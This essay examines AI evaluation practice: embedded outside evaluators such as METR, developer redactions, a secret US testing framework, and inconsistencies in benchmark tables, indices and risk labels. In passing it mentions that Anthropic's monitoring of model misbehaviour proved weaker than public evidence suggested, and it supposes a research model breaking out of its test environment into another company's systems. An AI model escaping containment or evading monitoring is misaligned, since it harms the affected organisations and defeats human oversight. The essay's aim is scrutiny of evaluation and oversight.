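In September 2026 several leading AI companies committed to letting outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to employees'. Anthropic gave details on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six people from METR have this kind of access, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

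Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The comparison with banks has an important limitation, because a bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank cannot end the examination, while METR works at Anthropic under an agreement the company chose to make.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that each works within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a complete report that appears two months after a model's release does not help a buyer who had to choose in the first week.

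Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and approves of the four assessors. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, and Mowshowitz argues that the agreements fall short of that pledge. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the agreements fulfil OpenAI's commitments under a separate White House Accord, as OpenAI claims.

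More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets out terms for such assessors. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. The signatories also want each developer to embed several organisations and encourage them to publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. Evaluators should disclose the terms of their work and the nature of their access, so that readers of a censored report at least know who could censor it.

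Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard, because its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot stop developers from using future access to influence evaluators. An evaluator who expects to lose the next invitation after a harsh report has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody pays them or mentions future access.

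One review by METR is some evidence that this pressure has not silenced it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used a model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR published these criticisms in May, and by August its staff were working at Anthropic with much more access. This single case cannot show what METR might have said if it had no interest in staying.

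### METR's redacted assessment

In September 2026, the American research institute Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, which asks how to ensure that the results of outside access are useful. Access lets an assessor form a well-founded opinion, but everyone else outside the company gets evidence only from what the assessor can publish.

METR's study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research is a hard case. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment but did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

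METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It described this estimate as very uncertain and would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main measurement is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the difference, it suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

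METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might help other developers move faster.

A developer could plausibly withhold evidence about what makes AI research faster because competitors would want it, or because spreading it could speed up progress that some people worry is already too fast. But the evidence could also be embarrassing, and a reader who sees only the redacted version cannot tell why it was withheld. An assessor who has seen both versions can help by judging the redactions, as METR did in 2025 when it read redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and commented on the differences. METR's *Updated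 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving it out was appropriate.

Readers of the November assessment can still infer that its main finding is METR's own and not a version that Anthropic approved, because METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had used its power to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on redacted information. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which they would not if Anthropic had been able to remove material silently. They can also see that the published estimates vary a good deal with the method of analysis, and that a figure of exactly two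 would be too precise.

Readers have to trust METR and Anthropic about the redacted evidence. METR could analyse only what it received, so its conclusion depends on Anthropic having provided accurate and reasonably complete data. Readers also cannot check how METR weighed that evidence, which is a serious limitation even if everyone was honest. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Another competent assessor might have read the same documents and estimated 1.4 instead of about two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that even within METR, this estimate was the judgement of most, but not all, of the staff involved.

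The best substitute for public checking would be a second assessor with the same access, who could say publicly whether they agreed. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that developers embed several organisations would allow this only if the organisations' work overlaps. If each one studies a different subject, no other assessor checks its findings.

METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"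 would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was true of the central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two.

A METR review dated 20 October covered another part of the same report, on the risk of models misbehaving in high-stakes settings. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In both cases, the private material was less reassuring than the public version. Two cases from one company do not establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that redactions leave the overall picture unchanged.

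An assessor's verdict is easier to use when it concerns a specific claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims and report the outcome publicly. METR gave verdicts of this kind in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers who cannot see the evidence still learn which of the company's claims an informed outsider accepts and which one it doubts. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models,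 not on what it had observed from current ones, so the filing does not settle whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

Readers can easily draw stronger conclusions from a result than the assessor did. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever better successors, less than a year away. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet a bottleneck. METR's main estimate describes how fast models had been improving up to October 2026. Extending it into 2027 assumes that nothing will slow that improvement, and readers can do little to test this assumption because most of the key evidence is redacted.

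### The undisclosed US framework and the Illinois audits

Readers of METR's assessment at least know what question it addressed. They know less about a US government framework for testing advanced models, which the White House said on 3 August 2026 was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies can volunteer to give the government a 30-day preview of their most advanced models. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is not, but the White House would not publish it, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) adds that the government had not said when companies would start using the framework. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still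 unpublished on 10 September.

There is a good case for keeping some of this secret. If the benchmarks tested skill at attacking computer systems, publishing the items could help attackers, and a developer that knew the threshold could tune its model to score just below it. But those reasons apply to the content of the tests and do not justify withholding which risks the government tests for, who does the testing or what happens when a model crosses a threshold. On Truong and colleagues' map, the framework belongs with private content and private design. It fits there more clearly than SEAL does, because Scale AI at least publishes the broad categories of its tasks.

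Secrecy can also affect competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that the government had largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A company that has read the rules can prepare for them while it trains its next model, but a smaller competitor that has not read them has to guess what they require. If the competitor's model then gets a bad result, customers cannot tell whether the model is poor or the company just did not know the rules in advance.

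The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the act that Illinois passed in July as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and are compulsory, unlike participation in the federal framework. Because they are annual, an auditor can check whether a company has dealt with the previous year's problems. A developer covered by the act will need another audit even after a critical one, whereas METR's access to Anthropic depends on the company's continued consent.

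A legal duty to commission an audit does not by itself make the audit public evidence. A regulator with the full report could act on it while other readers saw only that the developer had passed. To judge what a pass meant, those readers would need to know which claims the auditor examined, how much access the auditor had and what the developer removed from the published version. A legal duty also only partly answers Bak-Coleman's objection. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, it can still give the next year's contract to another firm, even though the law requires an audit.

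## What summary tables leave out

Readers learn little about the evidence behind a result from a score in a table, just as they would from being told only that a developer passed an audit. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of reporting an evaluation as a flat triple of model, benchmark name and score. For example, a table might list "Model A, coding benchmark, 68%" and "Model B, coding benchmark, 64%".

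### The cell and the row

| Criterion | What A's cell omits | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | All the tasks are short functions, three quarters of them in Python | With equal numbers of Python and Java tasks, A and B would tie |
| Validity | The interval around A's lead runs from −0.6 to 8.6 points | Chance could explain the lead |
| Transparency | A's developer ran the test, left out 12 tasks with faulty checks and withheld 380 of the rest | The tester had an interest in the result, and outsiders can inspect only 20 tasks |
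| Reproducibility | The versions, prompt, scaffold, time limit and number of attempts | If each model had five attempts and any success counted, B would lead by 17 points |

Some omissions are harmless once a reader knows about them. Even if A had failed all 12 of the excluded tasks and B had passed them all, A would have 272 passes out of 412 (66.0%) and B 268 (65.0%), so the exclusions cannot have changed the order. But the reader needs to know both how many tasks were excluded (12) and how many were kept (400) to work this out.

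When two scores in the same row of a summary table come from different companies, the test set-up often differs as well as the model. Readers can miss this because the shared heading makes the scores look like measurements of the same thing. The model may be the only difference if one tester ran both models with the same set-up.

### GPT-5 and the 477 tasks

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and called it state of the art on key coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 74.9%. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 (*Claude Opus 4.1*, 2025). In a table, GPT-5 would lead by 0.4 points.

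The two percentages have different denominators. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they could not run on its infrastructure, according to a footnote in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). GPT-5 therefore solved about 357 of 477 tasks, while Anthropic's figure covers all 500.

| Treatment of the 23 tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| As each company published its score | 74.9% of 477 | 74.5% of 500 |
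| GPT-5 fails all 23 | 71.4% of 500 | 74.5% of 500 |
| GPT-5 passes all 23 | 76.0% of 500 | 74.5% of 500 |
| Neither model attempts them | 74.9% of 477 | Between 73.3% and 78.1% of 477 |

To beat 74.5% on the full benchmark, GPT-5 would have had to solve at least 16 of the 23 missing tasks, and the published scores don't show whether it would have.

Treating 71.4% as GPT-5's real score would be unfair. In a caption, OpenAI describes the missing tasks as ones whose solutions did not reliably pass on its infrastructure. If that refers to the benchmark's own reference solutions, even a correct answer from a model could have failed. There is also good evidence that OpenAI did not choose the 23 tasks to help GPT-5. Before GPT-5 came out, Anthropic had noted that scores for OpenAI models covered only 477 tasks, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes these as a fixed subset. OpenAI also listed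 the 23 missing tasks by name, so any company with saved results could work out its own model's score on the same 477.

Seven of the missing tasks come from a single project, the plotting library matplotlib, so they are not a random sample. The two companies also used different set-ups. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short extra prompt telling it to verify its solutions thoroughly, while Anthropic ran Opus 4.1 without extended thinking in a simple scaffold with two tools. The 0.4-point difference amounts to two tasks out of 500, which is far too small to rank the models even if everything else had been equal. OpenAI's tables compared GPT-5 only with OpenAI's earlier models, so a journalist who wanted to compare it with Claude had to take Claude's score from another page, with different footnotes.

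### The launch tables of September 2026

Four companies released AI models in the first week of September 2026, and all four published scores on DeepSWE, a test of long coding tasks. The scores were 67.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, points out that these scores do not come from one controlled experiment, although they look like entries on one leaderboard.

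Google and Meta took much of each table from other sources. According to Marie, Google's competitor scores are mostly the other companies' own reports, and Meta took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) reports that Meta's own 75.4% was not on that leaderboard two days after the launch. The DeepSWE row in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* therefore compares the company's own run with runs by others. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so Muse Spark's lead over Astra is about one and a half tasks.

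Marie sees nothing wrong with quoting a public score if the source is clear and the conditions match. The quoted score may even be better than the one a company would get by running a rival's model in an unfamiliar set-up. The danger is that a company gives its new model the newest harness, the highest effort setting and a long search for good configurations, but quotes old or rounded numbers for its rivals. Meta tried to avoid one form of this with the first Muse Spark. *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* explains that Meta used the more favourable of each rival's own score and its own attempt to reproduce that score, although for coding and agent benchmarks it relied mainly on rivals' own scores. That policy is generous to competitors, but it puts results from different methods in the same row.

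Two companies can report very different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. The table uses figures from Meta's page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Anthropic's launch figures as reproduced in CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1*.

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (business workflows), Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
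| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 18.1% | 46.7% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use, partial credit), Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 68.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 65.7% | 62.7% |

In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, more than twice as high as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Meta's table gives Sol 46.7%, so combining the two would make the older model look better. Marie thinks that gaps this large must come from differences in the benchmark's version, the harness, the tools, the budget or the scoring. Opus 5 is ahead of Sol wherever a table scores both, so comparisons within a table seem more reliable than comparisons between tables, though this evidence covers only two models and two benchmarks.

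A footnote explains part of the OSWorld difference. OpenAI used the official settings on a subset of tasks that work without internet access, whereas Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading, according to its system card. Google copied Anthropic's 75.4% into its own table. Companies can thus repeat a score without the conditions behind it, which stay in a document that few readers open.

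The column headings are just as unreliable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says that the two are the same model with different safeguards, and that only Fable is generally available. In OpenAI's table, the column headed "Claude Fable 5.1" covers three different systems. The score on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, comes from Mythos. On a health benchmark, OpenAI used answers from Opus 5 wherever Fable refused. Most other rows show Fable alone. The safeguards can noticeably affect scores. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic printed Fable and Mythos side by side and, in a footnote, attributed a 5.1-point gap on the coding test Terminal-Bench to the safeguards.

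OpenAI's own column has a similar problem. Each score is the highest the model reached at any effort setting, so a buyer may find no single setting that produces the whole column. Meta's column is for Muse Spark's "max" setting, which was then in limited preview for the company's partners, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). The version on general sale scored slightly lower on Artificial Analysis' index. The table shows none of this, nor does it show the price of a task. Meta promoted the model's efficiency, but TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026) reports that independent tests found higher costs per task.

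Blank cells in a summary table need explaining too. Three biology and chemistry benchmarks in OpenAI's table have no Fable scores because the Fable models refused most of the questions. Other blanks have no explanation, and may mean only that nobody ran the test.

OpenAI deserves credit for its 17 footnotes, without which outsiders could not have found most of these differences. One of them weakens an impressive comparison. On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, but according to the footnote, Sol's score is an artefact of a limit on the number of turns, and Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. With that higher figure, Astra's score is about 3.4 times Sol's rather than seven times.

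Published tables also change. Vellum, a software company, copied OpenAI's Terminal-Bench 4.0 row as 57.7% for Astra and 42.0% for the older Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's page now has 57.9% and 44.5%. Astra scores higher in both versions, but anyone who cites a launch table should give the date they read it.

### What the Evaluation Cards study found

Reuel and colleagues have measured how common such gaps are. Their project, Evaluation Cards, collects published results from developers, leaderboards and other testers, gives each model and benchmark a single name, and checks what information accompanies each score. To decide what to check, they reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed people who run or use evaluations (the paper gives the number interviewed as 12 in most places and ten in others). By June 2026 the collection had 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816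 models and 635 benchmarks.

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the record include the basic settings for a rerun? | 96.5% of 50,461 triples lack at least one |
| How much of a 28-field description exists for each benchmark? | 10.7% at the median |
| Who reported the result? | A single party for 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Do different organisations' scores agree? | In 94 of 181 groups with several reporters, they diverge by more than 5% |

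Each triple in the first row consists of a model, a benchmark and a metric. Most tests have only two basic settings, the temperature, which was missing from 93.9% of triples, and the maximum output length, which was missing from 95.6%. Tests of agents also need a plan and a set of limits, and no agent result included them. On 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

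The collection has 213 results for GPT-5 from 19 organisations, and 95% of these results lack a basic setting. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranges from 84.7% to 98.9% depending on who reported it.

98.2% of pairs have only one reporter, so readers of tables can almost never compare a score with a second one. This is perhaps the most important finding for them. Single reports from developers were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Agent scores also depend most on the scaffold, so a second report would be especially useful for them.

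The figure of 94 out of 181 needs more caution because it covers only the few cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric. Only 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with several reporters showed a divergence. On MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, the check flagged six of the 166 models that had more than one source.

The study also applies the same 5% threshold to every benchmark and ignores sampling error. On a 30-question test, two questions are worth 6.7 points, so two careful testers could easily exceed the threshold by chance. A three-point gap on a 10,000-question test would be much too large to attribute to chance, but it would fall below the threshold. Some of the 94 divergences are therefore probably noise, and the study probably missed some real disagreements.

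Errors in matching names could also distort the count. Reuel and colleagues warn that their software may treat two different benchmarks as one, which would create false disagreements, or split one benchmark into two, which would hide real ones. One of their examples lists MMLU-Pro scores for Llama 3.2 of 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different models.

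The 96.5% figure is safer, because only a great many errors would change its meaning. But it measures only what reached the collection, so a temperature that a developer gave in a footnote would count as missing if the software did not pick it up. The two settings are also a very minimal standard, since a record can contain both and still omit the prompt, the type of hardware or the random seed. The collection also doesn't include all published results, and it overrepresents English-language benchmarks and leading models.

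### Composite indices

A table of 30 benchmarks is hard to take in, so some publishers combine many scores into one. The combined score depends on which tests the publisher includes and how much weight it gives each one. One of the best-known examples is the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Reuel and colleagues list 15 benchmarks under the firm's name.

The choice of tests can reverse a ranking. OpenAI calls Astra the world's most intelligent model. Excluding composite indices, its launch tables have 16 rows with scores for both Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and Astra leads in 15. OpenAI also prints the Artificial Analysis index, on which Fable 5.1 leads 65.7 to 61.2. OpenAI chose the tests in its rows, some of them internal, and Artificial Analysis chose a different set. Neither has a theory of intelligence for deciding which tests belong, a problem Raji and colleagues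 raised about general benchmarks.

Weights matter as well. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 97.6% to 87.8%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, Fable leads by 65.0% to 57.2%. An index of these two tests with equal weights puts Astra ahead by 77.4 to 76.4. If mathematics counts for 40% and the other test for 60%, Fable is ahead by 74.1 to 73.4. In general, if one model leads by *d* on the first test and trails by *e* on the second, it leads on the index only if the first test's weight is more than

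*e*/(*d* + *e*)

Here that is 7.8/17.6, or about 44%. Few readers would have a firm view on whether mathematics should count for more or less than 44%.

When an index weights tests equally, the tests with the widest spread of scores have the most influence on the ranking. In OpenAI's table, scores on the science test GPQA Diamond range only from 92.6% to 96.0%, while scores on AutomationBench range from 17.4% to 41.4%. In a simple average of the two, differences on AutomationBench would largely decide the order. An index can therefore come to measure mainly performance on the tests that are still difficult, even though its name and weights stay the same.

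Publishers replace tests that have become too easy, which breaks comparisons over time. On 2 September, Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 1.3, at its max setting, a score of 62 on the Intelligence Index. The firm's reference page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, lists a score of 37 for the same setting on an index of the same name. The two scores most likely come from different versions of the index, but a reader who had only the numbers might think the model had become much worse. OpenAI avoids this problem by giving the version, v4.1.1, in its table.

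### Risk labels

A risk label compresses evidence further than an index, because it replaces numbers with a category. In August 2024, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o rated the model's persuasion risk as "medium". OpenAI had tested text and voice separately, against thresholds it had registered in advance. The text tests measured whether articles and chatbots generated by GPT-4o changed people's opinions on political topics. Overall, they were no more persuasive than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, which put text just over the threshold for medium. In the voice tests, GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. OpenAI rated voice as low risk.

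OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk separately for text and voice, then used the higher rating, for text, as the overall persuasion rating. It rated the whole model medium risk because its rule was to use the highest rating among four categories, although the other three were low. A reader who saw only "GPT-4o: medium risk" could not tell that the rating came from persuasion, that it applied to text and not to voice, or that text had only just crossed the threshold. Someone worried about automated phone calls would have found less cause for concern in the voice results.

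Taking the highest rating makes sense when the label decides whether a company may release a model, because a low risk in one area does not reduce a high risk in another. An average would have hidden the text result. But the rule makes the label a poor description of the model. GPT-4o would have received the same label if it had beaten the human writers in every comparison, as long as OpenAI still judged that result to be medium.

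A label can also change when the model's test results do not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", and attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A table of ratings would make the new models look more dangerous than the old ones, although part of the change was in Anthropic's confidence in its own judgement. Readers can also lose track of which system a label describes. OpenAI says that Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, but it measured the model's hacking skills without the safeguards that ordinary customers get.

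### The case for compression

Policymakers and buyers have good reasons to want a short answer. All the policy interviewees in the Evaluation Cards study said that policymakers have little time and need clear takeaways. One called the time saved by having the information in one place "huge". *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

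If a tester publishes no summary, most people will read somebody else's, perhaps a newspaper's, rather than the full report. Whoever wrote that summary will know less about the test. The tester is usually the best person to decide which caveat matters most, provided that readers can check the choice.

Readers can also see things in a table that they would miss in long reports. The disagreement over AutomationBench is obvious when three companies' numbers appear side by side, but it would be very hard to notice across three separate system cards. Reuel and colleagues found their divergences only because they had first reduced thousands of reports to a common format. Summaries do harm mainly when readers cannot trace them back to the evidence.

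### Formats that keep the evidence within reach

Reuel and colleagues replace the flat triple with a path of five levels. The first two are the family, a group of related benchmarks, and the composite, a named collection such as the Artificial Analysis index. Below these are the individual benchmark, the split (a part of the benchmark, such as its algebra questions) and the metric (the scoring rule). A reader can follow the path from a general claim down to the score behind it. In the invented case, the path would separate "coding benchmark, Python, share passed on one attempt" from the corresponding result for Java, and readers would see B's lead in Java at once.

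The path identifies what the tester measured but not how, so Evaluation Cards attaches warnings to each score and shows them in two reader modes. Research mode lists the missing settings and the differences between set-ups. Summary mode, the default, gives the same facts in plain language, for example that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. It also briefly notes what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and who it is for. Both modes draw on the same record, so a policymaker and an engineer can discuss a score using the same source.

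These notes rely on benchmark descriptions, many of them written by software built around a language model. The software checks the descriptions for factual accuracy but not for completeness, so a true but minor caveat could take the place of a serious one. A single caveat also can't suit every reader. For example, a firm that writes only Python doesn't need a warning about Java. Reuel and colleagues report positive reactions from interviewees, but they found them through their own networks, and a systematic test with users is still to come.

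The project also produces a new summary number, a badge showing what share of a model's record is fully documented, such as 36%. The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the project, describes the badge in its guide *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high figure as proof of good testing, when it only shows that the record is well documented. To help prevent such misreadings, the guide includes examples of what readers can responsibly say. They can report how many of a model's results come from independent evaluators, but the coalition advises against calling any model the safest based on the cards.

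The site's rules on missing and conflicting results would also improve launch tables. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, the site leaves unpublished scores blank rather than estimating them. When a developer and an outsider have both reported a result, it keeps both and labels who reported each. Under that rule, a table would list several OSWorld scores for Opus 5 instead of only the one the table's publisher preferred.

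A simpler improvement is to print the uncertainty beside each score. Vals AI's *Muse Spark* (2026), a page on an independent testing firm's website, does this, with margins from ±0.33 points on one benchmark to ±5.23 on another. It also lists the run settings underneath, but gives the temperature only as "default", which makes the list less helpful. Vellum gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for the scores in Anthropic's table on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. With these, readers can see that Fable 5.1's 52.6% is clearly higher than Fable 5's 24.7%, but that Opus 5's 29.0% is not. For models with similar scores, an interval around the difference, like the one for A's lead, would be more useful.

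Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail. It would list what reviewers found when they checked the benchmark, which tasks they removed, any unstated requirements that the tests impose, the steps taken against leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro left no such trail. OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate a model's score without the faulty tasks.

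The second score, which covers only the clean tasks, is the most useful part of this proposal because it lets readers see how much the faulty tasks affect the result. If a model scores 80% on all the tasks and 79% on the clean ones, readers need not worry much about its total. But there will be fewer clean tasks, so the second score will have a wider uncertainty interval. An audit trail also takes a lot of work to produce, since OpenAI needed several engineers for each task it reviewed.

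Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for instance, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test, but gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe how it had built or checked the test. A company could not publish the verdict on each task without revealing the tasks, but it could say how many it had checked, how many it had removed and what the model scored on the rest.

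### The running example redrawn

The original table was meant to show which model is the better programmer, but its two numbers could not establish that. The new version has a row for each narrower claim that the test provides evidence about. The intervals for Python and Java are calculated as if the two models' results were independent, so they are probably a little too wide.

| Claim | Model A | Model B | A's lead (95% interval) | Main caveat |
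|---|---|---|---|---|
| A solves more short functions in this mix of languages | 68% of 400 | 64% of 400 | 4 points (−0.6 to 8.6) | Chance could explain the lead, and three quarters of the tasks are in Python |
| A solves more short Python functions | 72% of 300 | 64% of 300 | 8 points (0.6 to 15.4) | The interval only just excludes zero |
| A solves more short Java functions | 56% of 100 | 64% of 100 | −8 points (−21.5 to 5.5) | B did better, but on only 100 tasks |

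Both models had one attempt and ten minutes per task, with the same prompt and scaffold, safeguards on, and no internet access. A program graded the answers. Two engineers re-marked 50 of them and disagreed with one mark.

A's developer ran and paid for the test. It left out 12 tasks with faulty checks and has published 20 of the 400. The full report gives the exact model versions, the dates of the runs and the prompt.

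A newspaper with room for one sentence could write, "Model A solved slightly more short coding tasks than Model B in a test by Model A's developer, but the difference may be due to chance."

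## Whether a result that fails a criterion is still evidence

Readers learn something from the newspaper's sentence about Models A and B, even though A's developer ran the test and withheld 380 of the 400 tasks. On a strict view of the three criteria, they should still set the result aside.

1. A result is public evidence only if people other than its producer can assess it.
2. To assess it, they need to know what the score means, how the tester obtained it, and whether it would recur.
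3. So a result that lacks validity, transparency or reproducibility is not public evidence.

The first premise follows from the definition of public evidence, but it doesn't specify who must be able to assess the result. Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing even a computer-checked theorem is basically an appeal to authority until one has studied it oneself. If every reader had to meet that standard, hardly any published science would count as public evidence. A more workable reading is that some competent outsiders can check the result and everyone else can learn what they found.

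Even then, a check may be possible only in principle. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The second premise is too broad, because different claims need different kinds of knowledge. If a research model once broke out of its test environment and into another company's systems, that shows such a breakout is possible, even if no one can reproduce it. Recurrence matters for a claim about how often such breakouts happen.

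The conclusion also treats each criterion as all-or-nothing. But the result is partly transparent, because A's developer published the prompt and 20 tasks, and neither premise defines how much transparency is enough.

### Evidence by degrees

On the alternative view, a result is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second, measures how strong the evidence is. Suppose a capable model passes a certain test with probability 0.9 and an incapable one with probability 0.3. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3. A reader who thought the model equally likely to be capable or incapable should now think it 75% likely to be capable.

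Now suppose the developer ran five independent tests of this kind and reports only that the model passed one. If the developer would have published a pass whatever happened on the other tests, the report shows only that there was at least one pass in five. A capable model manages that almost every time, and an incapable one 83% of the time. With *n* tests, the ratio is

(1 − 0.1ⁿ) / (1 − 0.7ⁿ)

For five tests this ratio is about 1.2, which raises the reader's estimate from 50% to only 55%. The report is still weak evidence because an incapable model would have failed all five tests 17% of the time, leaving the developer with nothing to publish. With ten tests the ratio is 1.03. As the number of tests grows, the ratio approaches 1, where a report would not change the estimate, but it never falls below 1.

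If the developer had disclosed all five results, the evidence could have been far stronger in either direction.

| Passes out of five | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is capable, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 11.6 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.026 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.0012 | 0.1% |

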